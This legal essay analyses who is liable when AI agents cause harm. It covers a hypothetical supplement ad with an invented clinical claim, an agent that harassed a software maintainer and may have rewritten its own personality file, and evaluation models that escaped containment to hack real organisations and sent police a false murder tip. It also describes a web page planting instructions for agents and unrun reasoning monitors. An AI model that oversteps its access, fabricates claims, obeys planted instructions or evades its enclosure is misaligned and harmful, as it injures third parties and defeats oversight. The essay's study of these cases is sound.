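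Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether an operator directed the harassment, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. He is probably right as far as the next victim is concerned, but the distinction matters for the operator, who either commissioned a libel or failed to supervise the agent.

Within the 75 per cent, it is also uncertain where some of the agent's instructions came from. The agent ran with a personality file, or "soul" document, that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The file also contained instructions not to be obnoxious or leak private information. It did not mention attacking anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how tame it was. But the standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator does not know when some of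 the more combative lines appeared.

If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the operator chose an agent that would argue. But if the agent added the line during an earlier run, it had begun to shape its own behavior days before Shambaugh rejected anything. An investigator trying to establish who made a choice may therefore need to examine older artifacts as well as records from the hours around the attack.

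The same agent also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library whose AI policy assumed that a person was responsible for each contribution. Manita and Amari quote a message from the project's mailing list warning that with an agent "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". The policy did have this gap, but a person had still made some of the choices, including setting up the blog and telling the agent to stop asking.

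### The supplement advertisement in four versions

Small changes to the supplement example can move the choice from one party to another, even when the customers receive the same email.

| Version | Who settled the false claim? | Who settled that it would go out? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller dictates the claim | Seller | Seller |
| The seller sets only a sales target | System | System, using access the seller gave it |
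| The seller approves the draft unread | System | Seller |
| A web page plants the claim | The page's author | System |

In the first version, the seller tells the agent to email customers that the supplement is clinically proven to lower blood pressure. The agent may choose the headline, the picture and the time of the mailing, but none of these makes the advertisement false. The seller chose the claim, even if the agent writes every sentence. If the agent invented a detail such as "in trials at three hospitals," that choice would be the system's, like the prison term in the libelous letter about a neighbor. A customer persuaded only by the mention of hospitals would have relied on something the seller never asked for.

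The second version is the original example. An honest advertisement could satisfy the instruction "Raise sales," so the seller did not decide that the agent would lie. Under Yao's questions, this is joint planning because the seller set a goal, a false health claim is an effective if disgraceful way to sell supplements, and the agent had access to the email account. The agent also crossed a high-risk boundary by sending medical claims to third parties without asking. Using the customer list to promote a different company's mattresses would have been drift.

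In the third version, the agent stops to ask for approval, and the seller clicks "approve" without opening the draft. The click makes sending the mailing the seller's choice, but not necessarily the claim in it, as with the last step in *Roommates.com*.

The design of the approval screen could change whose choice it was. If the screen showed a short email with the medical claim in its headline, the seller could easily have seen the claim and stopped the email, so it seems reasonable to treat the approval as adopting the claim. A seller who read the claim and approved it would have made it their choice too, whoever wrote it first. But if the screen showed only "Send campaign to 4,000 customers?", the seller approved a mailing without a real chance to adopt or reject its contents. Yao puts similar weight on whether the user had a meaningful chance to verify the act.

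A seller might also avoid the gate by switching the agent to an autonomous mode. Yao regards this as a separate decision, which may increase the user's share of the fault if the user understood it. But in Yao's view, permission to "send replies autonomously" does not include permission to invent damaging facts about someone. The system still determines what the emails say, even though the seller chose to let them go out unread.

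In the fourth version, an outsider who wrote a web page deliberately chooses the false claim. The page contains instructions for AI systems to describe this type of supplement as clinically proven, and the agent opens it while researching rivals. A human visitor might not see the instructions, but the agent follows them, and the phrase ends up in the advertisement. A shopper could lose money to a similar trick. The startup founder Bretton Auerbach told CBS News that an agent with a credit card might mistake a phishing site for a legitimate one and paste in the card number.

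An agent that follows instructions on a stranger's web page has a weakness, and its developer may have to explain why. But that weakness doesn't mean the developer or the seller chose the claim.

Yao's four questions do not reveal the outsider's role. The seller set a goal, the advertisement served it, the agent had permission to read web pages and send email, and it sent the claim without confirmation. The answers are the same as for the second version, even though the system invented the lie there and a stranger planted it here. A fifth question would separate the two cases: did the harmful content first enter the run as an instruction in something the agent read? The question has to specify an instruction because agents routinely read false and misleading pages, and may also misapply accurate ones. For example, if the agent pastes a rival's true claim into the seller's advertisement, the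 rival has not planted anything.

### Examining the system instead of the run

A log may be incomplete, or may show only a vague instruction followed by a harmful act. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose looking mainly at the characteristics of the AI system. Mukherjee and Chang, who also wrote *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think that highly autonomous systems can hide the connection between a person's request and the harm.

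In one example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user asked only for a report, and the developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that a court examine three observable characteristics of an AI system, each as a stand-in for something the law normally looks for in a person. *Goal-directedness*, or how the system pursues objectives, stands in for intent, *predictive processing* for foresight, and *safety architecture* for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of the causal connections among the AI systems, the developer, any company that trained the model further, the deployer and the user, and use the findings to divide the fault among the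 humans. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the machine to the people behind it and never treats the machine as a legal person.

They compare it with the Roman law of slavery. A slave could not be sued, but could trade with a fund the master had set aside, called the *peculium*. The master was fully liable for deals the slave made on his direct orders, but liable only up to the fund's value for deals that arose from managing it. The $500 advertising budget resembles such a fund, and a similar cap might suit an agent that orders too much advertising space. The cap is a poor fit for the false claim, because an agent can invent a medical trial without spending any money, and the resulting illness could cost far more than $500.

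This approach raises sensible questions about the supplement agent: how hard the developer had optimized it for sales, whether it could have recognized that the claim had no support, and whether anything checked its medical statements. In El and Zou's experiments, training on shoppers' preferences increased misrepresentation, which suggests that optimizing for sales can make a measurable difference.

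The approach also detects patterns that a single log cannot show. If a hundred sellers type "raise sales" and the agent invents clinical trials for thirty of them, those thirty logs together are evidence that the product is badly designed, even though each one alone would look like one seller's bad luck.

But examining the design cannot establish whether this seller dictated the claim. An agent might pass on a seller's lie even if its developer was careful, and a reckless developer's agent might write an honest advertisement. It makes sense to examine the run first, and then the design if the user did not choose the harmful feature.

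The matplotlib incident would be hard to investigate with either approach. The operator switched among models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did, and the personality file may have changed over time. An investigator would struggle to say which design to examine. The log would help more, but an anonymous person holds all of it except the GitHub activity and has reasons not to share it.

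### Gaps in every instruction

The definition of when the choice passes to the system may seem too broad. Every instruction leaves something open, so if the choice passes whenever the user leaves a gap, it passes in every run and the distinction is useless.

Most gaps in an instruction do not matter, because they have nothing to do with the harm. The seller, for example, also left open the font and the hour of sending. Other gaps are easy to fill. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight has not mentioned paying the airline, but anyone would understand that the agent will pay the fare. An instruction can therefore cover a step without stating it, if an ordinary reader would take the step to be part of the request.

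On this reading, "raise sales" includes advertising and probably some exaggeration, but not a made-up clinical trial. Cases between these are harder. An agent told to raise sales might write that customers "feel healthier within days", which some readers would take as routine sales talk and others as a medical claim. How much the seller's instruction determined that wording is a matter of degree, and a court might have to decide it.

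Some instructions leave an agent less choice than they seem to. Suppose a seller tells an agent to persuade people with high blood pressure that a useless supplement will replace their tablets, without dictating any false statements. No honest advertisement could persuade them of this, so the seller has already decided that the advertisement will lie and has left the agent to choose only which lie to tell.

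### Users who prefer to stay vague

A seller who suspects that honest advertising won't work might say "raise sales" to avoid asking for a lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use machines in this way. Participants instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid, such as reporting the roll of a die. The researchers varied how participants gave their instructions. In one condition, participants chose biased or unbiased data for the machine to learn from. In another, they set a high-level goal that put profit or honesty first.

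People asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. An earlier version of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that the effects held whether participants chose to delegate or had to. If the effects had appeared only when participants had a choice, they might have shown only that people who cheat prefer to use machines.

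Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to language models and to human agents. Participants did not consistently ask the machines for more cheating, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. When the instruction was to cheat only partially, the AI "sometimes struggled with the nuance" and behaved more dishonestly than the human agents, according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025). In such cases the system partly determines how much cheating follows from the user's decision to cheat.

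Older research is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to choose the human agents who gave away the least. It also cites a finding that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine as with another person. But in the study's own experiments, delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group must work together to avoid a shared loss.

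The experiments by Köbis and colleagues partly support the suspicion that some users give vague instructions to disguise what they want. A participant who chooses to put profit ahead of honesty can guess what the machine will do. But the supplement seller had no such option on the screen, and many people who type "raise sales" simply want more sales, so a vague instruction is not evidence of bad intent.

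A seller who uses an open instruction as a disguise chooses a method they expect to produce lies, but the system still chooses the particular claim. The difference between these choices narrows as the seller learns how the agent behaves. A seller who reads the first false advertisement, is pleased with the sales and types the same two words the following month knows how the agent is likely to interpret them, so the instruction is no longer open in the same way.

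The operator of MJ Rathbun came close to this position. Telling the agent "You respond, dont ask me" before the attack was reckless, but it was not an instruction to attack anyone. Leaving the agent running for six days after the post appeared is harder to excuse, because the operator already knew it might attack again if someone rejected its code.

### What the developer settled in advance

Differences among models in Petrova and Burden's sales simulations suggest that an agent's choices depend a great deal on how the developer trained the model. The developer also decides what the agent may do without asking. Saying "the system chose it" can therefore wrongly imply that no person had a part in the choice.

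This is a good reason to continue the inquiry after ruling out the user. The developer determined how likely the model was to invent evidence and whether anything would stop it, but not every step the model took. Training gives a model tendencies, and a model that tends to invent evidence could make any of thousands of different false claims in a given run, or none.

The default personality file for MJ Rathbun's software included an invitation for agents to rewrite it, so whoever wrote the file had decided that an agent's character could change without its operator's involvement. The operator kept that default and the agent may have used it, so all three could have contributed to a line like "Don't stand down".

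In some cases the developer alone chooses the harmful feature. Suppose the developer had given the supplement agent standing instructions, which the seller never sees, to describe every health product as "clinically proven" because earlier tests had shown that the phrase increases sales. The seller would type the same instruction and the customers would receive the same email, but the developer would have chosen the false claim before the seller opened the program.

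## Knowledge, intent and foreseeability when no person chose the harmful step

In the original example, the supplement agent invented the claim "clinically proven", no person reviewed it, and the customer fell ill. A court therefore cannot ask what anyone was thinking when they chose those words, as it could if the developer's staff had written them into the agent's standing instructions. Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended, knew or should have expected, so the customer's chances of success depend heavily on which of these the legal claim requires.

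*Intent* is the hardest to prove. People intend a result when they aim at it and, for many purposes under US law, when they are practically certain it will follow. *Knowledge* is awareness of a fact, for instance that an advertisement is false. *Foreseeability* depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected, so it isn't strictly a state of mind, and a defendant who never thought about the risk can lose. The supplement seller did not intend the false claim or know about it, but a reasonable seller might well expect an agent told to raise sales to overstate something.

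### What the companies had told their models to do

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to the test, a set of hard exercises in exploiting software. The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In October, it added that another model had sent police a false tip about a murder.

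| Incident | What the company asked for | Limits it set | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer | An isolated test environment | Blocked, except for a service that fetched software packages |
| Anthropic, three organizations | Break into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden answer | The prompt described a simulation without internet, but put no systems off limits | Open by mistake |
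| Anthropic, police tip | Invent and perform tasks on random web pages | No logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions | Open on purpose |

No person chose the victim in any of these cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". But people did decide to remove some protections. OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and both companies ran their hacking tests without the misuse filters used in their public products, to measure what the models could do. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that none of the hacking incidents happened in ordinary commercial use and that their causes were materially different.

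Anthropic first said that its models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. One model had recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Another kept insisting that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited its records to make it more obvious that the internet was real, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

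Anthropic calls one fault it found "recklessness", meaning a model's willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In law, recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and a court would look for it in the people who ran the test. They thought the internet connection was off, so their mistake looks more like carelessness, even if the model was reckless in Anthropic's sense.

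### Why hacking law probably does not apply

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did what these models did would be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the companies probably did not violate the act, partly because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent, issued within days of the disclosures, does not make it easier to treat the software itself as the offender.

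In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) make the best argument for liability. They suggest that a part of the act covering someone who "recklessly causes damage" might fit a company that switches off safeguards and then runs a highly capable hacking model with some connection to the outside world. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but a prosecutor would still have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the models to enter a computer they had no right to enter.

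Cohen and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet and crashed many of them. He had not intended the crashes, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines and misjudged only how fast it would spread, whereas OpenAI built an enclosure to keep its models out of such machines. A prosecutor could therefore cite *Morris* to argue that the damage need not be intended, but the case does little to make up for the lack of intent to break in.

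Their other example, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limit. A federal court in Georgia let a hacking claim proceed after a remote software update allegedly damaged a car's system. Porsche did not mean to cause the damage, but it sent the update deliberately.

The programmer Mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, takes the opposite view to most lawyers. He argues that the break-ins followed foreseeably from deliberate design choices, which establishes criminal intent, and that this intent carries over when someone tries to hack one system and ends up in another. The companies did want their models to break into systems, but they wanted them to break into test systems that the owners had set up for that purpose. If a locksmith tells an apprentice to open the practice safe and the apprentice opens the safe in the shop next door, the locksmith never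 intended a burglary, so there is no guilty intent to carry over. Treating every foreseeable result as intended would also erase the distinction between carelessness and intent, for example between a driver who kills someone through carelessness and one who means to kill.

Foreseeing a result can come close to intending it if the result is certain enough. According to OpenAI's own account, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was getting disallowed internet access. After an outage in early July, the security team blocked the routes it knew about, and testing resumed. The leaders handling that outage had not grasped what the earlier signs meant. If they had known that the models would get out again and had restarted the test anyway, a prosecutor would have a much better case. OpenAI says they believed they had dealt with the problem, which would help in defending against hacking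 charges but hurt in defending against a negligence claim.

Legal experts told the Associated Press that any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). A June 2026 executive order directs the US attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but setting priorities can't remove an element of the crime. British law would probably give the same result. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorized access, which appears to be missing here.

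Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Malice isn't the test for intent, since someone who breaks into a computer out of curiosity still intends to enter it. Delangue still wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to attacks, although Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not plan to sue for the time being. By the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

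### The false police tip

The October disclosure involves no break-in, so the mental element can be considered apart from arguments about what counts as access. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

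Pennsylvania makes it an offense to pretend to give police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who typed those words into the form would fit that description almost exactly. But nobody at Anthropic knew that the form existed or that the tip was false. The staff may have been careless in allowing a model to submit forms on websites they had not chosen, but they did not knowingly lie to the police.

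A rule based on knowledge would have covered little of the delay in reporting a fake tip that an Anthropic model sent to police. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable", but Anthropic knew about the tip for only the last nine days. A duty to report what one knows would have begun on 28 September. Covering the period from July would require a duty to check what one's agents are doing.

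Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and the other incidents it disclosed that day as much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with "minimal real-world impact". That seems right about the effects, since a filter marked the tip as spam and it never reached investigators. The police were more concerned that a system had presented fabricated information as coming from someone who knew about a homicide.

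### Knowingly helping someone else

Knowledge matters most when a company's system helps another person do wrong. The usual claim is *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly giving substantial help to a wrongdoer. The Supreme Court set out its limits in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, yet recommended its content and did too little to remove it.

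The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It said aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies knew in general that terrorists were among their users, but the family had not connected the companies to this attack. Their recommendation software treated the group's videos like anyone else's. Offering everyone the same service and failing to stop some users from misusing it was not enough for liability. The Court also weighed knowledge and help together, so a defendant who gives more direct and extraordinary help may be liable with less specific knowledge.

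In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow approach to copyright. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox kept many of those subscribers connected, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox. It held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing isn't enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but objected that the majority had needlessly closed off other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

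Together the two cases help a developer whose user gives an agent a harmful task. Suppose a seller dictates the lie about blood pressure and the agent puts it into an email. The developer knows that some of its thousands of customers will lie, but under *Taamneh* this general knowledge would probably not make it the seller's accomplice. The comparison with *Taamneh* is weaker if the agent improves the lie, because the developer's system then gives more than the standard help of a telephone line. *Cox* also concerns liability for what users do, but a company whose own system makes an infringing copy may be directly liable under copyright law, whether or not it knew it was infringing.

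Neither case fits the original supplement example. An accomplice must have a wrongdoer to assist, but here the seller meant no harm and the agent isn't a legal person. Criminal law works the same way. Courts reserve accomplice liability for deliberate participation, not negligence, as Just Security explains. If the agent alone chose the lie, the customer can't claim the developer knowingly assisted anyone's fraud and has to find fault in the developer's or seller's own conduct.

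### When a company knows what its software has processed

In *Bouck*, the case about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, human scammers committed the fraud, so there was somebody Meta could have assisted, but Meta could say that no employee had known about the ads. Judge Seeborg held that Meta could not claim ignorance on the ground that software reviewed its ads.

The holding is attractive because a company shouldn't be able to claim ignorance by replacing an employee with a program. If an employee had read and approved an ad promising daily returns of 30 per cent, Meta could hardly deny knowing the ad's contents. *Taamneh* is also easier to distinguish than it first appears, because Meta reviews ads before it runs them, whereas the Supreme Court saw no sign that the platforms in *Taamneh* had screened material before users uploaded it.

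Eric Goldman and Rebecca Tushnet both object to this part of the ruling, and there is good reason for doubt. A human reviewer who reads an ad may realize that it's a scam. But a program may compare the ad with known patterns, find no match and approve it without anyone learning that it is false, and fraud claims depend on the falsehood. An email provider's spam filter likewise processes every message a blackmailer sends. If processing a message counted as knowing about it, the provider would know about all of them, and *Taamneh*'s distinction between general and specific knowledge would mean very little for any company with a filter.

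Courts could draw the line in at least three places.

| A company knows a fact when... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| an employee learns it | It rewards companies for having nobody look |
| its software flags it for the company to act on | It may discourage companies from building detectors |
| the information is anywhere in its systems | It makes almost every large service all-knowing |

The second position seems the easiest to defend. A company that builds a detector for fake investment ads has decided in advance which result should matter to it. If the detector flags an ad and the company runs it anyway, the flag should probably count for as much as a memo from a junior employee. If the detector passes the ad, the company's fault is at most that it built a poor detector. On this view, *Bouck* would depend on what Meta's software reported about the ads, which the plaintiffs could not have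 known before seeing Meta's records. The judge may therefore have been right to let the claim past the first stage, even if the broad statement about software is wrong.

Existing law covers some attempts to avoid knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a defendant is *willfully blind* if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. A supplement seller who has seen the agent invent one medical trial and then turns off the preview to avoid seeing another could meet this test, but a seller who never thought to look could not.

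Knowledge can also be divided among a company's employees. OpenAI's team had seen the disallowed internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood its significance. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this, especially when a claim requires intent, because combining facts that innocent employees knew separately doesn't show that any of them intended wrongdoing.

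AI agents also produce an unusual kind of record, their written reasoning. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and continued. Others refused to take part. OpenAI therefore had text that identified the problem while it was happening, but its usual monitors of model reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

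That text can hardly be called OpenAI's knowledge. A model can generate a doubt as easily as a justification, and Anthropic's September findings give reason not to take either at face value. But OpenAI would have known if the monitor had been running and had paged an engineer. A rule based only on knowledge therefore gives a company some reason to leave the monitor off. Negligence law gives it a reason to keep the monitor on, because the availability of a cheap monitor that would have caught the problem is evidence that a careful company would have used one.

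### The type of harm and its exact mechanism

A negligence claim doesn't require anyone to have known what the agent would do. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and the result then depends largely on how precisely one describes the harm. Nobody foresaw that Claude Haiku 4.5 would send a made-up sighting to the Philadelphia police. But someone who lets a model perform tasks on random websites without forbidding it to submit forms could foresee that it might submit something false to someone who would take it seriously.

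A Scottish case and an English one reached different results when a foreseeable danger caused harm in an unexpected way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later, burning a man nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash.

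The approach in *Hughes* lets most claims about agents proceed, while that in *Doughty* would block many of them. The user and the developer leave the agent to choose its route, so its route to a harm is nearly always a surprise. If a plaintiff had to show that the defendant could foresee the route, the defendant would escape liability because it had delegated the choice. American law generally favors the broader description. The influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, but doesn't require the defendant to have foreseen how those harms would come about.

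"The agent might do something harmful" is too broad a description of the risk, because it is true of every agent and would make every harm foreseeable. A workable description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The agent may make untrue health claims" suggests checking health claims before they go out, and "the agent may commit the user to a large payment" suggests asking the user first. By that standard, the supplement customer has a good argument on foreseeability. Heyneman's unwanted bill for the Davos sponsorship was foreseeable too, though he would be suing over his own agent.

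OpenAI could argue that its models escaped through software flaws that nobody had known about. That is a strong defense if the question is whether the company could have foreseen those particular flaws, but a much weaker one if the question is whether it could have foreseen an escape attempt. A company that sets a model to attack software inside an enclosure should expect it to attack the enclosure too. Klonick (2026) goes further in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, where she treats the breach as an ordinary failure of control and writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She wrote this in July, and the fuller account that OpenAI published in August partly complicates it. The enclosure was closed, but the company had seen agents get through it before, which arguably makes a stronger case for negligence than an open door would.

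Anthropic's models, by contrast, could reach the internet without exploiting an unknown flaw, because the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. The exact misunderstanding between the two companies may have been hard to predict, but misconfiguring a test environment is a common mistake.

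Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and not locking its cage, although he hesitated to call the models tigers. The owner can be at fault without foreseeing whom the tiger will bite. Each disclosure makes the next incident easier to foresee. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to plead ignorance, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* makes the same point about negligence suits. California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy but still lets them argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

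### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would leave some harms without anyone to answer for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behavior and control it.
2. A machine that learns doesn't just follow rules its makers wrote, and its behavior changes with experience.
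3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot, in principle, predict or control everything it does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.

Conclusion: for some of its actions, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic. Later events support the second and third premises. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized", and Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed how badly one of its models could behave.

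The first premise is the weak one. The law routinely holds people liable for harm they could not predict in detail, as it did the post office for the explosion in *Hughes*. Nobody at OpenAI controlled each step of the break-in, but people did control whether the test ran, what it could connect to and who was watching. Mortoray accuses AI companies of using the gap to avoid prosecution. His claim about intent goes too far, but he is right that an unpredictable step can follow from a deliberate decision to run an unpredictable system.

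A defender of Matthias could reply that blaming OpenAI for a badly sealed test isn't the same as blaming it for breaking into Hugging Face, which no person chose to do. That is true, but it hardly matters for negligence, where the wrong is the badly sealed test itself. It matters a great deal for crimes and other wrongs that the law defines by intent or knowledge. Even extreme carelessness isn't a decision to hack someone, and although a court can describe a foreseeable harm broadly enough to cover what happened, it can't do the same with an intention.

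The law professor Gabriel Weil warned in 2026 that acts which would be criminal for a person might leave no one liable when an AI agent performs them. Such a gap would matter less when the victim has suffered a large loss and can sue for negligence than when the loss is small or hard to price. The police in Philadelphia lost almost nothing to the false tip, so a claim for damages would be pointless. But when a person lies to the police about a murder, prosecutors don't need to prove that the lie caused a loss. Mishcon de Reya suggests a possible new offense of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. This could make the people who set the system running criminally liable, but an offense limited to cyberattacks would still not cover the tip.

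## Who must answer for the agent

A person can owe compensation for harm they neither did nor chose. If a courier carelessly hits a cyclist, the courier's employer must usually pay, even if it trained the courier well and checked the vehicle's brakes. This is *vicarious liability*, or liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to them. New York similarly makes car owners liable for the careless driving of anyone who borrows the car with permission.

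The supplement customer may likewise have grounds to sue the seller or the developer, although neither chose the false claim. The customer would have to prove something different against each.

### The deployer and its agent's promises

In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed a flight to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada then refused him the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The law firm Lerners reports that a small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled for Moffatt.

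In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline paid $650.88 in damages for its own carelessness, not vicariously for its chatbot's. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, explains that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline was therefore liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement that someone relies on to their loss. This basis is narrower than a rule that companies answer for whatever their chatbots tell people. Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and a company with records of careful testing might have a better defence.

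The reasoning applies to the supplement customer, who relied on an email sent in the seller's name. It would not help Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, because he never relied on the post. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

Promises and purchases raise a different problem, which the law of *agency* covers when the agent is human. The person the agent acts for, the *principal*, is bound by a deal if they permitted it (*actual authority*), led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission (*apparent authority*), or accepted the deal afterwards (*ratification*). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not as a legal agent. But nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated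 systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms.

The best argument for holding deployers to such deals is that outsiders cannot see the private instructions deployers give their agents. Deployers also chose to use the agents and hoped to profit from them. The Munich court that ruled on Google's AI Overviews reasoned similarly, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The main objection is that outsiders who know they are negotiating with software may have little reason to think it can spend large sums. A hotel can reasonably accept an agent's booking, but the organisers of the Davos event had weaker grounds for assuming that Heyneman's agent could commit him to $31,000. Rules about authority also decide only who is bound by a deal, so they would not cover compensation for an illness.

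### When the supplier becomes the deployer's legal agent

A developer can itself be the legal agent of the business that uses its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and every employer turned him down. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he and other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools disproportionately reject people by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not their employer.

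According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court in San Francisco did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. But it found that Workday could be an "agent", because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The federal discrimination statutes include an employer's agent in their definition of "employer", as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. The agent here is the company, not its software. A spreadsheet that sorted applicants by an employer's own rules would hardly make its maker an agent, since the employer would not have delegated any decision.

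On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on that of its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected this argument because, under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. She struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

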